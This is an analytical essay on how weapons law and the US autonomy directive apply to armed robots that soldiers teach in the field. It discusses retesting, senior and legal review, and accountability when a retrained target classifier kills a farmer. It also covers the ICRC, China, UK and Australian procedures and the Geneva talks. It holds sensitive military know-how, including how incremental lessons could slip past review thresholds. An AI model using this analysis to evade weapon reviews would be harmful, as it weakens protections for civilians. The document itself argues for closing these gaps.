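A unit might, for example, teach its robots three lessons. In the first, an unarmed carrier learns to cross a river, as in the Army Research Laboratory's scenario. In the second, the sergeant teaches the armed guard robot a new covered approach to its firing position. In the third, an operator corrects the guard robot after it fails to recognise pickup trucks with machine guns mounted on the back. This correction changes which objects the robot's software treats as targets.

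| Lesson | Retesting under the directive | Senior review | Legal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed carrier crosses a river | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Armed robot takes a new route | Plainly required if the lesson changes the software; arguable if it only stores a route | Not required while a person selects each target; otherwise arguable | Arguable |
| Armed robot's targets change | Plainly required | Not required while a person selects each target; otherwise plainly required if the change is substantial and outside the approval | Plainly required under the directive; strongly arguable under Article 36 |

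The carrier is the easy case because the directive excludes "unarmed platforms". A vehicle that carries blood and batteries is also hard to describe as a weapon, means or method of warfare under Article 36. That might change if the unit gave the carrier a laser to mark targets for aircraft, since it would then be part of how the force attacks. Without the laser, neither text requires anyone to test whether the carrier can cross safely. Ordinary Army safety rules may require such a test, and the unit must still take precautions for civilians when it uses the vehicle.

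### The new route

Whether the directive covers the armed robot's new route depends on what counts as a change to the system. If the sergeant's drives alter the weights of a learned policy, the software differs from the version that testers approved, and "any further changes" plainly covers it. If the robot merely stores her route as a line on a map, the lesson is more like a soldier entering waypoints, which is normal use. The directive doesn't distinguish between these cases, and the testing office can ask for very little under the word "appropriate".

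Whether the route calls for a legal review is arguable for similar reasons. The route doesn't affect what the gun can do, and most lawyers would probably leave it to the commander planning the operation. But a habit of approaching along farmhouse walls could repeatedly put families behind the robot's targets. A lawyer who knew about the habit might reasonably call it a modification of how the weapon fights.

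If the robot could select its own targets, the new route might also require senior review. The directive requires this review when a weapon's intended operational environment differs substantially from the approved one. Teaching a robot approved for open desert to enter a village would probably meet that threshold, but teaching it to use a second tree line in the same valley wouldn't.

### The changed targets

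Suppose the operator shows the robot eight pictures of armed pickups and marks them as hostile. The software learns to flag pickups with something long and thin in the back, so it also flags a farmer's truck loaded with irrigation pipe.

As long as the captain must approve each target, the robot stays semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The directive still applies, because it defines semi-autonomous weapons to include those that find possible targets and point them out to an operator. The retesting rule and the rule on legal review of modifications both cover the correction.

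The directive's wording is harder to apply if the robot can fire without the captain's approval. It requires a new senior review if an approved weapon's "intended target sets" have changed so substantially that they fall outside the approval. The unit intended to add armed pickups but not farmers' trucks, so the addition of farmers' trucks, the most dangerous result of the lesson, isn't strictly a change in the *intended* targets.

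The same sentence also covers changes to a weapon's "system algorithms", with no mention of intention. An engineer might object that the algorithm is unchanged and only the numbers inside the network differ. That use of the word is defensible, but it would defeat the rule's purpose, because those numbers determine which trucks the robot attacks. An updated directive could settle this by referring to changes in learned behaviour.

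Small lessons could also escape review one at a time. If each lesson changes the robot's label on 1% of a standard set of test pictures, the difference between one version and the next would seem trivial, but after 20 lessons as many as 20% of the labels could differ from those that reviewers approved. The directive correctly compares a modified weapon with the one "previously approved", so a unit has to keep a working copy of the approved version to make that comparison.

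Testers could retest the corrected software on pickups quickly, since a computer could run 299 stored pictures of harmless trucks in seconds. If the software wrongly flagged none of them, testers could be 95% confident that it would wrongly flag fewer than 1% of such trucks. That confidence depends on the pictures resembling the trucks near the post, and a library that engineers assembled before the deployment might contain no pictures of irrigation pipe.

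Some corrections only reduce what a robot attacks, as when an operator teaches it to stop flagging ambulances. The retesting rule still applies because the target set has changed, but it would be wrong to leave ambulances at risk for weeks while waiting for the test. The unit could immediately block attacks on anything resembling an ambulance with a separate written rule, then have the lesson tested before it changes the classifier.

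### How to review a weapon that keeps learning

In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. An autonomous robot whose criteria for identifying targets change with each lesson is an obvious candidate for that ban. The ICRC also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, and restricting the rest by type of target, place, duration and scale.

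China has also singled out learning, but more narrowly. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five characteristics of the weapons that concerned it. One was "evolution", meaning that a machine learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. Another was that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts. A ban limited to weapons with all five characteristics would cover very few weapons, because almost any military would fit an off switch.

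Others would let a weapon learn and have lawyers review the learning process. The original review would set out which soldiers may teach the weapon, what they may teach it, which limits no lesson may override and which tests must follow each lesson. Lessons within those bounds would not need a new review. US regulators already accept a similar arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes to its AI software and how it will test them. If the Food and Drug Administration approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking permission for each one.

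This approach depends heavily on what the robot can learn. The Jackal's navigation software had eight adjustable settings. If each has a minimum and a maximum, engineers could try all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of extremes in simulation, though the worst combination of settings might lie somewhere between them. The models on Fury's vehicles have about 10 billion parameters, and nobody can explore what they might learn in the same way. Medical devices also rarely face an enemy trying to mislead them, but an enemy who knew that a robot learned from local traffic could arrange the traffic to mislead it.

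The most cautious way to permit learning is to freeze the weapon between reviews. The robot records drives and corrections, but it keeps running the approved version until engineers have trained a new one and lawyers and testers have cleared it. Everyone then knows that the version in use has been reviewed. But known faults stay in the field longer, and a soldier who has reported the same mistake three times may stop using the robot.

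Freezing seems right for the software that recognises targets, because a bad lesson there can kill someone before anybody notices it. Bounded learning is easier to accept for movement, provided that the bounds include minimum distances from people and houses. Targeting and movement then need separate software, because in a single network that handles both, a driving lesson could change how the robot labels a truck.

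Britain and Australia have published outlines of their review procedures, though not the reviews themselves. According to the Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), military lawyers at the forces' doctrine centre in Shrivenham examine a weapon at several stages of its procurement. Australia described its procedure in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, and in a 2019 paper it presented legal review as one layer in a "system of control" that also includes testing, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures.

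The layered approach suits a taught robot fairly well, since a later layer might catch a habit the robot learned after the legal review. But neither country's outline seems to specify how much a weapon may learn before it needs another review.

### Who answers for an unlawful lesson?

Suppose the corrected robot has permission to attack armed vehicles by itself in a fixed zone at night. It fires on the truck carrying irrigation pipe and kills the farmer.

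An operator who deliberately trains a robot to attack civilians is as responsible, in principle, as one who aims a gun at them. But war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and this operator wanted the robot to recognise armed pickups. Carelessness may still be an offence under military law. A US soldier who negligently skips a required test can be charged with dereliction of duty, which carries a far lighter penalty than a war crime.

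A commander can be guilty of a subordinate's crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. That doctrine applies poorly to robots, because a machine can't commit a crime and its operator may not have committed one either. The commander's own decisions are a better basis for liability. A commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it can't tell armed trucks from farm trucks may be launching an indiscriminate attack.

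It can be hard to establish what a commander approved. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches drones at a formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. The drones then hunt for individual tanks. If these attacks break the law, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. Teaching a robot in the field adds a similar uncertainty, because a commander may approve a mission without knowing that a lesson the night before changed what the robot attacks.

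The developer might face a civil claim if the learning software was defective, but US courts often protect military contractors that built equipment to the government's specifications and warned it of dangers they knew about. The developer could also argue that the robot was safe on delivery and that the Army changed it. That defence would be weaker if the developer had advertised that soldiers could teach the robot.

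Legal responsibility falls most reliably on the state. Under a 1907 Hague convention that binds the United States, and under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. Nobody has to prove that a particular soldier is guilty. But an honest and reasonable mistake about a target may not violate the law, and the farmer's family might then receive only a voluntary payment.

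### Does teaching create a new gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because it isn't fair to blame a manufacturer for what its machine does if the manufacturer can't predict what the machine will learn. Robert Sparrow applied a related argument to autonomous weapons in 2007 and concluded that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine could fairly be blamed.

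Field teaching weakens this argument in one way, because the operator who chose the eight pictures deliberately shaped the robot's behaviour. An investigator with good records would therefore have more people to question than after an accident with an ordinary weapon.

Each of them knew only part of what mattered. The operator knew about the lesson but perhaps not that farmers used the road at night. The captain knew about the farmers but not about the lesson. The developer knew that eight pictures were too few but didn't know that anyone had used eight. Together they knew enough to prevent the death, but each could truthfully deny having foreseen it.

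Long before robots learned from soldiers, an intelligence error led a US aircraft to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three people. The CIA had placed a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong location. A committee set up by the UN war crimes prosecutor for the former Yugoslavia concluded that the aircrew weren't to blame for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders weren't criminally responsible for relying on another agency's mistake. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The United States paid China $28 million for the damage and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead.

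Teaching could make an old gap much more common, though it probably doesn't create a new kind. A wrong target location is one error in one file, whereas a unit whose soldiers all teach its weapons could introduce such errors every week, in a form that nobody can check against a map.

Assigning specific duties would close much of the gap in accountability. If a captain must sign the record of each lesson before the robot uses it, the captain cannot deny knowing about it, and an operator who loads an unsigned lesson has clearly broken a rule. The gap would remain when everyone followed sensible rules and the software still learned something nobody could reasonably have predicted. The state could then compensate the victim's family, but there might be no individual it would be fair to punish.

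### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade, under a UN treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Since 2017, a formal group of government experts has held the talks. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can hold up an agreement.

About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States doesn't support a ban and has argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The UN had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026. Just Security attributes the failure to reach one partly to disagreement over how to define the weapons.

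In 2019 the participating states adopted eleven guiding principles. One repeats the duty to review new weapons, and another requires people to remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon throughout its life. None addresses what should happen when a weapon keeps learning after its review.

The experts were still discussing draft text in 2025, according to Just Security. In November 2026, governments decided to develop international rules. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

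There is therefore still no agreed international rule on weapons that adapt. A ban on unpredictable weapons might cover the robot that learned to flag irrigation pipe, but the text would have to specify whether a weapon must be predictable only on the day of its review or for as long as soldiers can teach it.
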